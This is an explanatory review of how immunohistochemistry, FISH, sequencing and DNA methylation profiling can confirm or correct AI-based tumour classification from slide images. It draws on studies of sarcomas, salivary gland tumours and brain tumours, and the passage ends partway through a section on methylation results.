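# Confirming AI-assisted tumour classification with immunohistochemistry and molecular tests

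## How a tumour is classified, and what a confirming test adds

Classifying a tumour means identifying its type and subtype from a tissue sample, and treatment depends heavily on the result. A pathologist, the doctor who makes the diagnosis, first examines a thin, stained slice of the tumour under a microscope. If its appearance leaves doubt, the pathologist orders further tests on the same tissue, such as antibody stains for particular proteins or molecular tests of the tumour's DNA or RNA.

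Many hospitals now scan their slides and read them on a screen. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can use these scans to detect cancer, name the tumour type and estimate some genetic changes from the image alone. The software makes mistakes, and the antibody and molecular tests can catch some of them. Those tests take days, cost money and use up tissue, and their results can also be wrong.

### From biopsy to report

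A biopsy is a sample of tissue, often a needle core about a millimetre wide. Laboratory staff soak it in formalin, which fixes it (halts decay and locks the proteins in place), set it in paraffin wax, and cut sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They stain one section with the routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours cell nuclei blue and most of the rest pink. The H&E slide shows the shape and arrangement of the cells but does not directly show proteins or genes.

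From this slide the pathologist draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the tumour types that could look like this, and uses it to decide what to do next. For tumours of muscle, fat and other soft tissues, *The Recent Advances in Molecular Diagnosis of Soft Tissue Tumors* describes the usual order as microscopy first, then panels of antibody stains, then a molecular test chosen to fit the remaining candidates and how likely each is. Many cases need only the first one or two steps.

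The final report combines all the layers into an integrated diagnosis. Brain tumours best show why the slide alone may not be enough. Weber, Hench and colleagues (2026), in *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches in a glioma-enriched FFPE stereotaxic biopsy*, studied 237 patients in Frankfurt whose needle samples averaged one cubic millimetre. In 82 of them, the tissue sections showed a diffuse glioma, a tumour that infiltrates the brain, with no sign of malignancy. Molecular results reclassified 27 of the 82 as glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. The current World Health Organization classification defines glioblastoma partly by genetic changes, and these tumours had the changes before their cells looked like glioblastoma, so the 27 slides had not been misread. A further test can therefore expose a mistake in reading the slide or add information that the slide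 does not contain.

### What each test measures, and what it uses up

Immunohistochemistry (IHC) uses an antibody that binds to one protein. An enzyme attached to the antibody leaves a coloured deposit wherever the antibody binds, so the pathologist can see whether the protein is present and in which cells. Some stains give indirect evidence of a gene change. For instance, a positive stain for the protein STAT6 points to the gene fusion (two genes wrongly joined) that causes solitary fibrous tumour, a soft tissue growth.

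Fluorescence in situ hybridisation (FISH) uses fluorescent probes to show whether a chosen stretch of DNA is broken, missing or multiplied. A sequencing panel reads the DNA of a chosen set of genes letter by letter to find mutations and fusions. Gene expression profiling measures how much RNA many genes produce. This pattern differs between tissues, so it can suggest where a cancer began.

DNA methylation profiling measures chemical marks at hundreds of thousands of sites across the genome. The pattern partly reflects the type of cell the tumour grew from. Software compares the pattern with a library of known tumours and returns a score for the best match. The most widely used software for brain tumours is itself a machine-learning model, so using it to check an AI that reads slides means checking one algorithm with another that uses different data.

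*Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the times in the table below. The FISH figure is from *Economic evaluation*, a costing study of breast cancer pathology. The tissue figures for sequencing and methylation are from *Optimising CT-guided biopsies of sclerotic bone lesions in cancer patients* and *Testing Meningiomas With Methylation Arrays*, respectively. Each reflects a single laboratory's protocol, and other laboratories use less tissue.

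| Test | What it measures | Time in the laboratory | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | One protein per stain | Hours to days | One thin section per antibody |
| FISH | Breaks, losses or extra copies at a chosen place in the DNA | About 21 hours, or almost three working days | Usually one thin section per probe |
| Sequencing panel | Mutations and fusions in chosen genes | 5–10 days | Ten sections of 6 µm, with at least 150 tumour cells in view |
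| Gene expression profiling | RNA output of many genes | Varies | Several sections; RNA degrades in fixed tissue |
| Methylation array | Chemical marks across the genome, plus gained or lost stretches of DNA | 1–2 weeks | Eight sections of 10 µm, for at least 250 ng of DNA |

Patients wait longer for results than the table suggests. Kurian, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming molecular neuropathology for adult brain tumor patients in the UK*, collected figures from 21 British brain tumour centres. In 2024 the first biopsy report, which includes IHC, took 5.3 days on average, and the integrated diagnosis took 21 days, up from 16 in 2021. The number of genomic tests more than doubled over those three years, and in 2024 only 6 of 20 centres met the 14-day standard for in-house analysis.

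The amount of tissue can be the tighter limit. One cell yields about 6 picograms of DNA, so even a small sequencing panel that needs 10 nanograms uses roughly 2,000 cells, according to *Progress in Image-planned and Real-time Image-guided Lung Cancer Biopsy*. Diagnosis, IHC and sequencing all use the same few millimetres of tissue, so an extra stain ordered to check an AI reading leaves less for the other tests. *A Multicenter Investigation of Minimally Invasive Sample Processing and the Pre-Analytic Assessment* reports that between 10% and 30% of small lung biopsies are inadequate for molecular analysis. The patient then either goes without a targeted drug or has a second biopsy.

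### How software reads a slide

A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image. At the usual high setting, each pixel covers a quarter of a micrometre and one image contains several billion pixels, far too many for a neural network to process at once. The software therefore cuts the image into small square tiles and discards those that show only empty glass.

Each tile then goes through a foundation model, a large neural network trained on millions of tiles from many organs and laboratories. Li, in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names UNI and Virchow among the better-known ones. The model turns each tile into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the tissue looks like. Because these features are general, developers can use them to build a tool for a particular tumour with relatively few labelled cases.

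The next step, aggregation, combines information from thousands of tiles into one answer for the slide. A common method is multiple instance learning, which Baviello, Capuano and Verna (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology*, describe as training with a single label for the whole slide, such as "mutated", without marking where the evidence lies. In the version with attention, the network learns to assign each tile a weight. The summary of the slide is the weighted sum Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ represents the features of tile *i*, *a*ᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A final layer converts that summary into a score, typically between 0 and 1.

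The software reports "cancer" or "order the stain" when a score is above a set threshold, and the opposite when it is below. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so someone has to decide how to balance the two.

No step in this chain measures a protein or a gene. A model that predicts a mutation from an H&E slide has learned which shapes tend to occur with the mutation in its training cases. Even a very accurate model can therefore miss the mutation in a patient whose tumour has it without those shapes.

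### Checking, selecting, replacing

Laboratories can combine an AI reading with an ancillary test (any test on the tissue beyond the H&E slide) in three ways, and even good evidence for one way only weakly supports the others.

A laboratory can check the software's classification of a tumour by running IHC or a molecular test. If the results disagree, the case goes back for review. A study of this use has to count the disagreements and establish which result was correct in each.

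AI can also select which cases get the test. In prostate biopsies, for example, software may determine which slides need a stain for basal cells. Li credits a breast-biopsy system, Galen Breast, with reducing unnecessary IHC use. Such selection predates AI. *Immunohistochemistry (IHC) Versus Genomic Profiling in Cancer* (Elshami, Abukhelaif and colleagues, 2026) explains that every breast tumour gets an IHC stain for the growth-signal protein HER2, and only those with an equivocal result go on to FISH. If nobody ever tests the unselected cases, their errors go undetected and the system looks better than it is, a flaw known as partial verification.

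Finally, AI can replace the test. Li uses the phrase "virtual molecular testing" for software that infers molecular changes from the H&E slide. Such software needs to be compared with the real test in all patients, including those with a negative prediction. The real test is then the reference standard, the result that the study treats as the truth. If the real test is wrong, the study counts a correct prediction as an error and a prediction with the same mistake as correct.

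### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly reports as negative. Both are calculated from cases whose true status is already known. A pathologist who has only the test result needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct. Both predictive values depend on how common the condition is among the patients tested, so a PPV from a referral centre full of difficult tumours will not hold in a general hospital.

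Studies of AI often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it does not show how many patients the software would miss at the threshold a hospital uses.

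The same measures apply to a confirming test if a wrong AI reading counts as the "case" to detect. In a hypothetical example, software misreads 50 of 1,000 slides. The confirming test detects 90% of the wrong readings (its sensitivity) and wrongly contradicts 2% of the right ones, so its specificity is 98%.

| | Test contradicts the reading | Test agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
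| Reading right | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Running 1,000 tests reduces the number of errors from 50 to five but produces 19 false alarms. The reading is right in 99.5% of the cases where the test result matches it (the NPV), and wrong in only 70% of the cases where the result contradicts it (the PPV).

That 70% matters because errors fall from 50 to five only if somebody resolves all 64 disagreements correctly. If the laboratory always lets the test overrule the software, the 19 false alarms become new misdiagnoses, and the total is at least 24. It may be higher, since a test can show that a reading is wrong without showing what the tumour is.

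The balance between errors caught and false alarms also shifts as the software improves. If 10 of 1,000 readings are wrong instead of 50, the same test catches nine, misses one, and raises about 20 false alarms. When the test contradicts the software, the test is then wrong about two times out of three. Testing every slide makes most sense when the software is often wrong. As it improves, the case grows stronger for testing only the slides it is most likely to have misread.

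### How ancillary tests go wrong

The 90% and 2% in the example are better than some real tests achieve. The longest record for IHC comes from NordiQC, a quality programme based in Denmark that sends identical unstained slides to hundreds of laboratories and grades the stained slides they return. Vyberg and Nielsen (2015), in *Proficiency testing in immunohistochemistry*, summarised the results for more than 30,000 slides from its first 12 years. About 20% of the breast cancer stains and 30% of the general ones were not good enough for diagnosis. The most common fault, which caused 27% of the failures, was in epitope retrieval, the treatment that exposes a protein after formalin has masked it. Badly diluted antibodies, weak detection chemistry and poor antibodies accounted for most of the rest.

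Pass rates vary widely between stains. In NordiQC's *Results* for 2025 and 2026, 98% of laboratories passed for MSH2, a DNA-repair protein, and 94% for p40, which helps to separate two common lung cancers. Only 64% passed for PAX8, a marker of kidney and gynaecological tumours among others, partly because some antibodies also bound to related proteins, and 34% passed for Melan-A, a melanoma marker. Nine in ten laboratories used the same Melan-A antibody, and only 26% of the protocols that used it were adequate, while two less popular antibodies passed every time. A good laboratory can also fail because of a faulty antibody batch. The pass rate for the oestrogen receptor, which guides hormone treatment in breast cancer, fell to 71% in one round, when most participants were using an antibody from a batch that the manufacturer was recalling, and returned to 91% in the next.

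NordiQC deliberately includes tissue with very little of the protein, and a laboratory that fails may still stain a strongly positive tumour well enough, so the failure rates are not rates of misdiagnosis. Vyberg and Nielsen found that about 90% of the inadequate stains were too weak or falsely negative. If that holds in daily work, a missing stain is weaker grounds for overturning an AI reading than an unexpected positive stain.

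A new stain needs only modest testing to meet the formal requirement for use. Under the College of American Pathologists' *Principles of Analytic Validation of Immunohistochemical Assays* (2024), a laboratory should test an ordinary diagnostic stain that it has developed itself on at least 10 positive and 10 negative tissues and reach 90% agreement with an earlier test or the expected result. A stain with 18 matches out of 20 would pass, but with so few samples, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from roughly 68% to 99%. The College uses the term "concordance" instead of "accuracy" because it considers IHC to have no gold standard for measuring accuracy.

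Even a technically perfect stain can mislead, because the protein is only a proxy for the gene. *Soft Tissue and Bone Tumor Diagnostics* notes that some inflammatory myofibroblastic tumours, which are rare soft tissue growths, lack the ALK protein that usually marks them because a different gene, *ROS1*, drives them. An accurate negative stain can therefore lead to the wrong diagnosis. Elshami and colleagues reviewed 15 comparisons of IHC with genomic tests and found agreement as high as 97.3% for HER2 in breast cancer. For ALK in lung cancer, agreement was 78.9% among 76 patients who had both tests, and nearly all the disagreements were tumours that were positive by sequencing but negative by IHC.

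Molecular tests can fail when a sample contains too few tumour cells. When tumour makes up less than about 5% of the sample, sequencing can easily miss a mutation, and laboratories usually want 20% or more. Methylation profiling needs an even purer sample, ideally with at least 70% tumour cells, according to Al Sharie and colleagues. In Weber and colleagues' study of very small brain biopsies, the methylation result matched the microscopic diagnosis in 75% of the 224 cases they could compare and was "no tumor" in 5%. Three gliomas that had looked malignant under the microscope matched normal tissue in the methylation test, but all three carried chromosome changes typical of a tumour. The microscopic diagnosis was correct in these cases, and a laboratory that relied on the methylation result would have wrongly rejected it.

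### When the reading and the test fail together

The calculation that left five errors assumes that whatever misled the software does not also impair the test. The test must miss the software's wrong readings no more often than it missed errors in the cases used to measure its 90% figure, and those cases probably involved well-sampled, well-fixed tissue.

Unrepresentative tissue is the clearest case in which this condition fails. Suppose that in 20 of the 50 wrong readings, the needle missed the part of the tumour that would have shown the correct diagnosis. A test on the same block lacks that tissue too, so it agrees with the software in all 20 cases. It exposes 27 of the other 30 errors. That leaves 23 errors that the test appears to confirm, more than four times as many as in the first calculation.

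*Pathology and Molecular Diagnostics in the Personalized Treatment of Lung Diseases* stresses that microscopy also guides the choice of tissue for molecular analysis. If the pathologist picks the wrong area on the slide, the wrong tissue is sequenced. The same would happen if software marked the wrong area.

Poor fixation can also make both the algorithm and the IHC less reliable. Baviello and colleagues list fixative type, section thickness and staining variation among the reasons an algorithm loses accuracy in a new laboratory, and *A study of HER2 expression in endometrial carcinoma* lists poor fixation among the most common causes of falsely negative IHC. A false negative of this kind can usually be detected, because most biopsies contain some normal cells that should take up the stain. If those cells are also unstained, the pathologist knows to distrust the result.

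A third link comes from the training data. Developers train models to predict IHC results by using past IHC results as labels. If the stain regularly misses a certain kind of tumour, the model learns to miss it too, and the shared mistake counts as a correct prediction when the model is compared with the same stain.

A test that works on a different principle helps distinguish tumours that look alike but differ in their genes. It doesn't help if the biopsy needle sampled the wrong place, which calls for more tissue from another block or another biopsy. Weber and colleagues cite earlier work on brain biopsies in which diagnosis under the microscope was correct in 76.5% of cases with one specimen and 88.2% with three.

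## Sarcomas and salivary gland tumours: how often molecular testing changes the diagnosis

Sarcomas are cancers of muscle, fat, bone and other connective tissue, and many look alike but differ in their genes. They account for about 1% of adult cancers, yet the current classification has roughly 170 types, so most pathologists see few examples of any one. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong operation or drugs. The best evidence on how often molecular testing corrects a diagnosis comes from studies of human experts, which provide a baseline for judging software.

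### How often testing corrects an expert

The main study is GENSARC, which ran at 32 French centres from 2009 to 2012. As *Advances in sarcoma diagnostics and treatment* explains, Italiano and colleagues enrolled patients whose tumours looked like one of six sarcomas, each with a known genetic change. A specialist sarcoma pathologist reviewed every case and gave a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a level of certainty before any molecular result was available. Laboratories then ran FISH on each tumour. For five of the six types they also used a second method, usually the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect.

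The molecular results changed the diagnosis in 53 of 384 patients (14%). A board of experts judged that 45 of those changes affected treatment or the expected outcome.

| Suspected sarcoma | Deciding genetic change | Patients | Diagnosis changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans (a skin sarcoma) | *COL1A1–PDGFB* fusion | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Dedifferentiated liposarcoma | Extra copies of *MDM2* | 30 | 7 (23%) |
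| Ewing sarcoma family | *EWSR1* fusions | 112 | 13 (12%) |
| Synovial sarcoma | *SS18* fusions | 97 | 16 (16%) |
| Alveolar rhabdomyosarcoma | *PAX3* or *PAX7* fusions | 46 | 7 (15%) |
| Myxoid or round cell liposarcoma | *FUS–DDIT3* fusion | 49 | 2 (4%) |

The rates for single tumour types are rough. The diagnosis changed in 7 of 30 dedifferentiated liposarcomas, which is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%. GENSARC also could not detect errors in the molecular tests, because their results became the final diagnosis. Patients entered the study only when someone suspected one of the six types, so a synovial sarcoma that nobody had suspected would not appear in the figures.

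In *The Impact of Expert Pathology Review and Molecular Diagnostics*, Kokkali, Boukovinas and colleagues (2024) studied a broader mix of sarcomas in Greece and measured the effects of expert review and molecular testing separately. Two sarcoma specialists, one per case, reviewed 119 diagnoses by general pathologists and changed 37 (31%), which altered treatment in 17 cases. Molecular tests, mainly an RNA sequencing panel for 86 fusions, then changed 29 of 110 diagnoses (26%) and altered treatment in 12 cases. A hospital without a sarcoma specialist may therefore correct as many diagnoses by sending slides to one as by ordering molecular tests.

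Most of the benefit behind the 26% figure came from resolving doubts that the specialist had already recorded. The published list of changed cases has 28 entries, two of them marked "no modification". In 16, the specialist had left two or three candidates open, and the test helped to settle the diagnosis. Only about four entries replace one named tumour with another, such as a presumed synovial sarcoma that turned out to be an extraskeletal myxoid chondrosarcoma.

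Other estimates fall on both sides of the French figure. Kokkali and colleagues cite two retrospective sequencing studies in which 9.1% and 10.5% of sarcoma diagnoses changed. They also cite a series of 84 uncommon, hard-to-classify tumours in which 32% of diagnoses changed, but this affected treatment in only 6% of cases. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Molecular Diagnostics in Sarcoma Pathology*, whole-genome sequencing led to a new diagnosis in 14% of 83 patients and a new treatment plan in 10%.

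The two prospective studies reported broadly similar numbers but made different recommendations. The French group wanted molecular testing to be mandatory for these sarcomas, even after expert review. The Greek group recommended it for selected cases, mainly those where the diagnosis was uncertain, the presentation was unusual, the suspected type had a known genetic change, or the result could affect treatment.

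### From look-alike slides to the deciding test

A molecular test can settle the diagnosis when one genetic change occurs in nearly every tumour of one type and is rare in tumours that look similar. The change may be a gene fusion or an amplification (many extra copies of a gene). Kokkali and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of sarcomas have a well-defined recurrent change. For the others, diagnosis depends more on appearance and IHC.

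Ewing sarcoma is an aggressive cancer of bone and soft tissue. On an H&E slide, its cells are small and round or oval, with little cytoplasm and uniform nuclei. Other sarcomas, carcinoma, lymphoma and melanoma can look much the same, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Histopathological Analysis to Assist Pathologists in Diagnosing Ewing Sarcoma* (Giner, Pastor-Naranjo and colleagues, 2026).

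IHC narrows the list of possible diagnoses. Stains for the muscle proteins myogenin and MyoD1 usually identify rhabdomyosarcoma, a cancer with features of skeletal muscle, and other antibodies help identify lymphoma and carcinoma. The remaining candidates may share markers, so the pathologist orders a test of *EWSR1*, the gene involved in most Ewing sarcoma fusions.

The usual FISH test for *EWSR1* rearrangement, called break-apart FISH, places a differently coloured probe on each side of the gene. The two colours sit together in a normal cell and separate if the gene has broken. The test does not show which gene *EWSR1* has joined, so it cannot distinguish Ewing sarcoma, in which *EWSR1* usually joins *FLI1*, from desmoplastic small round cell tumour, in which it joins *WT1*.

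RNA sequencing identifies both partners in a gene fusion. In one Greek patient, the specialist could not decide between an Ewing-like tumour and a malignant nerve sheath tumour. Sequencing found *EWSR1–FLI1*, which established the diagnosis of Ewing sarcoma and indicated the intensive chemotherapy specific to it. In three other patients suspected of having Ewing sarcoma, sequencing helped to exclude it and spared them that treatment.

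Break-apart FISH for *EWSR1* misses the few Ewing sarcomas that carry a *FUS–ERG* fusion and leave *EWSR1* intact. Some fusions also occur in more than one type of tumour. The College of American Pathologists lists *EWSR1–ATF1* for both clear cell sarcoma and angiomatoid fibrous histiocytoma, a tumour that rarely spreads. The Greek team changed one diagnosis from clear cell sarcoma to angiomatoid fibrous histiocytoma after finding this fusion, but the fusion alone was not enough to distinguish the two.

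Negative results are even weaker evidence, because a panel can only exclude the fusions it covers, and 15 of the 26 real changes on the Greek list relied on them. The Greek panel's published contents include two *SS18–SSX* fusions but not *SS18–SSX2*, which the College counts among the common ones in synovial sarcoma. In two patients, a negative panel still contributed to a diagnosis of nerve sheath tumour rather than synovial sarcoma.

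A positive result can also be wrong. The specialist had diagnosed one Greek sample as an atypical ossifying fibromyxoid tumour, but it tested positive for *EWSR1–FLI1*. This result misled the clinicians and pathologists for a time. Because it did not fit what they saw on the slide, the laboratory repeated the test, and it came back negative.

### What slide-reading software achieves

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, is the most demanding test of sarcoma software so far. The researchers trained classifiers to choose among 14 diagnoses, covering sarcomas and tumours that resemble them. The labels were unusually reliable because at least three specialists had reviewed each case, with IHC, molecular results and clinical information. The training set was 835 slides that one specialist hospital had stained and scanned.

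The team then compared how the seven models performed on 280 more slides from the same laboratory and on 813 slides from 74 institutions. Six were foundation models, and the seventh, ResNet50, was an older type of network included for comparison. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

| Model | Slides stained in one laboratory | Slides stained in 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
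| TITAN | 93% | 87% |
| Virchow | 92% | 86% |
| UNI-v2 | 94% | 84% |
| PRISM | 88% | 81% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91% | 74% |
| Path Foundation | 91% | 74% |
| ResNet50 | 82% | 47% |

Every model lost accuracy when the staining varied, and their ranking changed. Adding 121 slides from other institutions to the training set significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2. The task was still easier than a pathologist's, because every tumour belonged to one of the 14 listed types. The 813 slides also came from the archive of the specialist hospital to which patients from elsewhere had been referred, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar staining than of how they handle unfamiliar patients.

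Giner and colleagues studied Ewing sarcoma and four other tumours, using 1,926 small cores of tissue from 729 patients in Spain and Italy. They propose using the software to choose the most useful stains and molecular tests when tissue is scarce. On the test set, its sensitivity was 97.1% for Ewing sarcoma but 76.0% for synovial sarcoma. The abstract gives an overall accuracy of 91.6% and no confusion between Ewing sarcoma and rhabdomyosarcoma. The results section gives 81.6% on the test set and six such confusions among 306 cores, which are the safer figures to use. The study had no external validation and left out the Ewing-like sarcomas with *CIC* or *BCOR* fusions, which are among the hardest to separate by eye. It also did not measure whether the software would have saved tissue.

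Thiesen, Domanskyi and colleagues (2025) assembled 867 images of childhood sarcomas from three hospitals and a research network for *Multicenter Histology Image Integration and Multiscale Deep Learning*. Their models separated rhabdomyosarcoma from other sarcomas with an AUC of 0.97, and alveolar from embryonal rhabdomyosarcoma with an AUC of 0.96. Both figures come from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of a collection and test on the rest. The team did not run a final test on images from a separate hospital, and the labels were whatever diagnosis the contributing institution had supplied.

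Doctors originally defined the alveolar subtype of rhabdomyosarcoma by its appearance, but treatment plans now depend largely on whether the tumour has a *FOXO1* fusion. *Predicting Molecular Subtype and Survival of Rhabdomyosarcoma Patients Using Deep Learning* (Milewski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10–15% of tumours with the alveolar appearance lack the fusion, and that these patients fare about as well as those with the embryonal subtype. Software that recognised the alveolar pattern perfectly would therefore still suggest the wrong fusion status for 10–15% of these tumours.

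Milewski and colleagues trained a model on fusion status in 321 patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.85 on 126 tumours from Switzerland and Germany. Few of those tumours had a FISH result, so the team used the pathologist's subtype for the rest. The external test therefore mostly measured whether the model agreed with pathologists about a tumour's appearance. It could not show how often the model was wrong about the fusion, the error a confirming test would catch.

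There is less evidence for salivary gland cancers. Secretory carcinoma and acinic cell carcinoma can look very similar, but an *ETV6–NTRK3* fusion identifies the secretory type. Ardila, Pineda-Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Based Radiologic, Histopathologic, and Molecular Models for the Diagnosis and Classification*, found one study that trained software to tell them apart, with 54 slides from 46 patients. The most accurate network was right 81% of the time, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 73%. Another network had the highest AUC, 0.86. With so few slides, one or two different readings could noticeably change these figures.

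An error rate of about one in five is too high to justify omitting the fusion test, particularly as the result can affect treatment. Drugs that block NTRK proteins work against several types of cancer with *NTRK* fusions. Kokkali and colleagues gave one of them, larotrectinib, to a patient whose tumour had looked like an ordinary leiomyosarcoma, a smooth muscle cancer, until sequencing found *ETV6–NTRK3*. A laboratory cannot name a tumour from this fusion alone, because it also occurs in tumours of a different organ.

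Ardila and colleagues found only two other slide-based AI studies of salivary tumours. One separated a benign tumour, pleomorphic adenoma, from the carcinoma that can arise in it, with an AUC of 0.97 in 83 patients. In the other, accuracy ranged from 19% to 85% depending on the network and the image size. None of the three studies tested its software on slides from an independent hospital.

### Whether the same tests would correct software

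If software mistakes an Ewing sarcoma for a rhabdomyosarcoma, a broad fusion panel will reveal the error by detecting *EWSR1–FLI1*, just as it would if an expert had made the same mistake. Molecular tests also exist for some lesions that software is known to have difficulty classifying. Before the extra training, Chai and colleagues' models performed poorly on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, two benign lesions that can be mistaken for sarcoma. In the Greek study, a *USP6* fusion identified one case of nodular fasciitis, and the absence of a *GNAS* mutation helped to distinguish a low-grade sarcoma from a myxoma.

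The 14% from GENSARC, by contrast, depends on which mistakes the reader makes. The French experts were judging six types of sarcoma, and the type they most often got wrong, dedifferentiated liposarcoma, is not among the 14 diagnoses that Chai and colleagues' models can give. A model with a fixed list will give such a tumour one of the listed diagnoses unless its developers have given it a way to decline. Software can also misclassify a tumour because of a stain colour that a pathologist would ignore. If it confuses a schwannoma with a neurofibroma, a fusion panel will probably not help, since neither of these nerve sheath tumours has a fusion that panels like the Greek one test for.

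Another difficulty is that the reading influences which test the laboratory orders. *The Efficacy of Molecular Analysis* (Benini, Gamberi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 3,051 molecular analyses of sarcomas at an Italian centre over 15 years. Only 16 used next-generation sequencing, which can check many genes at once. Nearly all the others tested for a particular change that the pathologist already suspected.

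If software misclassifies an Ewing sarcoma as a synovial sarcoma and the laboratory tests only *SS18*, the negative result casts doubt on the classification but does not identify the right diagnosis. If the software instead misclassifies a synovial sarcoma as a schwannoma, the laboratory may see no reason to order a fusion test, and the mistake goes into the report. GENSARC avoided this problem by testing every enrolled patient, but a hospital that uses software to choose its tests would not have that protection.

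Small tissue samples also limit how often molecular testing can correct a diagnosis. Seventeen of the 110 Greek specimens, mostly biopsies, had too little material for sequencing. Some results arrived after the clinician had already chosen a treatment.

None of these AI studies reports how many of the software's mistakes a molecular test would have corrected. Existing data may be enough to work this out for some of them. Chai and colleagues' labels drew on molecular results, so a researcher could check, for each misread slide, whether the patient's result contradicted the software's diagnosis, agreed with it or had no bearing on it. A new study could follow GENSARC's design and record the software's diagnosis and score before anyone runs the test. To avoid partial verification, it would also need to test the tumours that the software classified with confidence.

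The largest study under way is University College London's *Artificial intelligence project for improved sarcoma diagnoses for patient benefit* (2025), which includes the work by Chai and colleagues. It is due to collect slides from up to 50,000 patients and run until 2033. It will compare the software's first choice with a diagnosis from a panel of pathologists, molecular tests or both. The number of further tests pathologists request is a secondary outcome. Because this observational study does not change anyone's care, it can count the tests pathologists ordered but cannot directly show how many they would have ordered with the software's help.

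### Methylation classifiers outside the brain

DNA methylation profiling could help when no single gene fusion settles the diagnosis, because the pathologist does not have to choose which gene to test first. It is best established in brain tumours. For sarcomas, *Advancing sarcoma diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (2025) describes a newer classifier that covers more tumour types, with more examples of each. It matched more samples to a type than the earlier version and agreed better with the microscopic diagnosis. However, it gave a definitive diagnosis or reclassified the tumour in only 6% of cases with inconclusive or ambiguous histology.

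The salivary classifier appears far stronger, but its accuracy comes from a small collection of cases. Ardila and colleagues describe a model by Jurmeister and colleagues that covers 20 tumour types and reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the types) of 99.1%. The developers had 363 cases, about 18 per type, and tested the model by cross-validation within that collection. They also used the methylation patterns to propose new subgroups. If such subgroups become classes in the model, high accuracy partly reflects how the classes were defined.

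The 99.1% for salivary tumours measures how well a classifier sorts tumours that already have an accepted label, while the 6% for sarcomas measures how often one helps when the pathologist is unsure from the slide. A classifier may fail to help because the tumour belongs to a type missing from its library, or because the sample contains too much normal tissue for a clear match. This second kind of figure is more useful for checking AI, because the slides that are hard for software to classify are likely to include many of these difficult cases.

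Data on the clinical use of methylation classifiers are still limited, according to *Clinical utility of sarcoma methylation classifiers in soft tissue sarcoma diagnosis* (2026), which covers 40 samples from 34 patients at one centre. A laboratory that uses methylation to check a sarcoma reading therefore needs a plan for samples that match no class, often a fusion panel or a specialist's review.

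## Brain tumours: checking an AI reading against DNA methylation

The World Health Organization (WHO) included methylation profiling in its 2021 classification of tumours of the brain and spinal cord. The Heidelberg researchers who developed the most widely used methylation classifier also helped build Hetairos, software that predicts the methylation result from an H&E slide. They ran both on samples from the same patients, so their figures show how many wrong AI readings methylation profiling would have caught.

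### Why methylation became part of the classification

The 2021 classification has more than 100 types and subtypes, and pathologists often disagree about which one a given tumour is. *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies that found substantial disagreement over diffuse gliomas, ependymomas and other tumours.

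Some tumour types have no characteristic appearance. *Tumors diagnosed as cerebellar glioblastoma comprise distinct molecular entities* describes 86 tumours at the back of the brain that pathologists had diagnosed as glioblastoma. After molecular testing, only 37 kept that diagnosis. Another 27 belonged to a type now called high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, and the methylation pattern decided the classification in 25 of them.

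*Pediatric brain tumors*, a review, explains that the WHO made methylation an essential criterion for diagnosing this astrocytoma and one other rare tumour, and a desirable criterion for several more. Methylation also helps define and distinguish two groups of ependymoma, PFA and PFB, which have different outcomes but no defining mutation or fusion.

### How the Heidelberg classifier reaches a score

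Capper and colleagues trained the first published version of the classifier on 2,801 reference samples in 91 classes, nine of them for normal or reactive tissue. It consists of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to methylation at particular sites and votes for one class.

A correct answer typically receives a larger share of the votes in some classes than in others, so the share is not a probability. A second statistical model therefore converts the votes into a score between 0 and 1, calibrated so that roughly nine in ten tumours scoring about 0.9 should belong to the predicted class. Capper and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 or more as a match.

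Version 12.8 of the classifier has 7,495 reference samples and 184 subclasses. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) groups the subclasses into classes, families and superfamilies, and the software adds up the scores within each group. If a tumour scores 0.50 for one subclass and 0.45 for another in the same family, the family score is 0.95. That is above the recommended family threshold of 0.9, even though the subclass remains uncertain.

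In cross-validation, version 12.8 chose the right subclass 95% of the time. Sill and colleagues also compared it with the earlier version on 97,213 tumours that the new version had classified with a score of at least 0.7. The earlier version reached that score for 82% of them. This comparison favours the new version, because it leaves out any tumour that only the earlier one could classify.

### How often methylation changed the diagnosis

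Capper and colleagues collected 1,155 tumours, many of them difficult cases sent in by other hospitals, and could profile 1,104. Pathologists made their diagnoses without seeing the methylation results. The methylation result matched the pathologists' diagnosis in 838 cases and differed from it in 139. The other 127 tumours did not match any methylation class.

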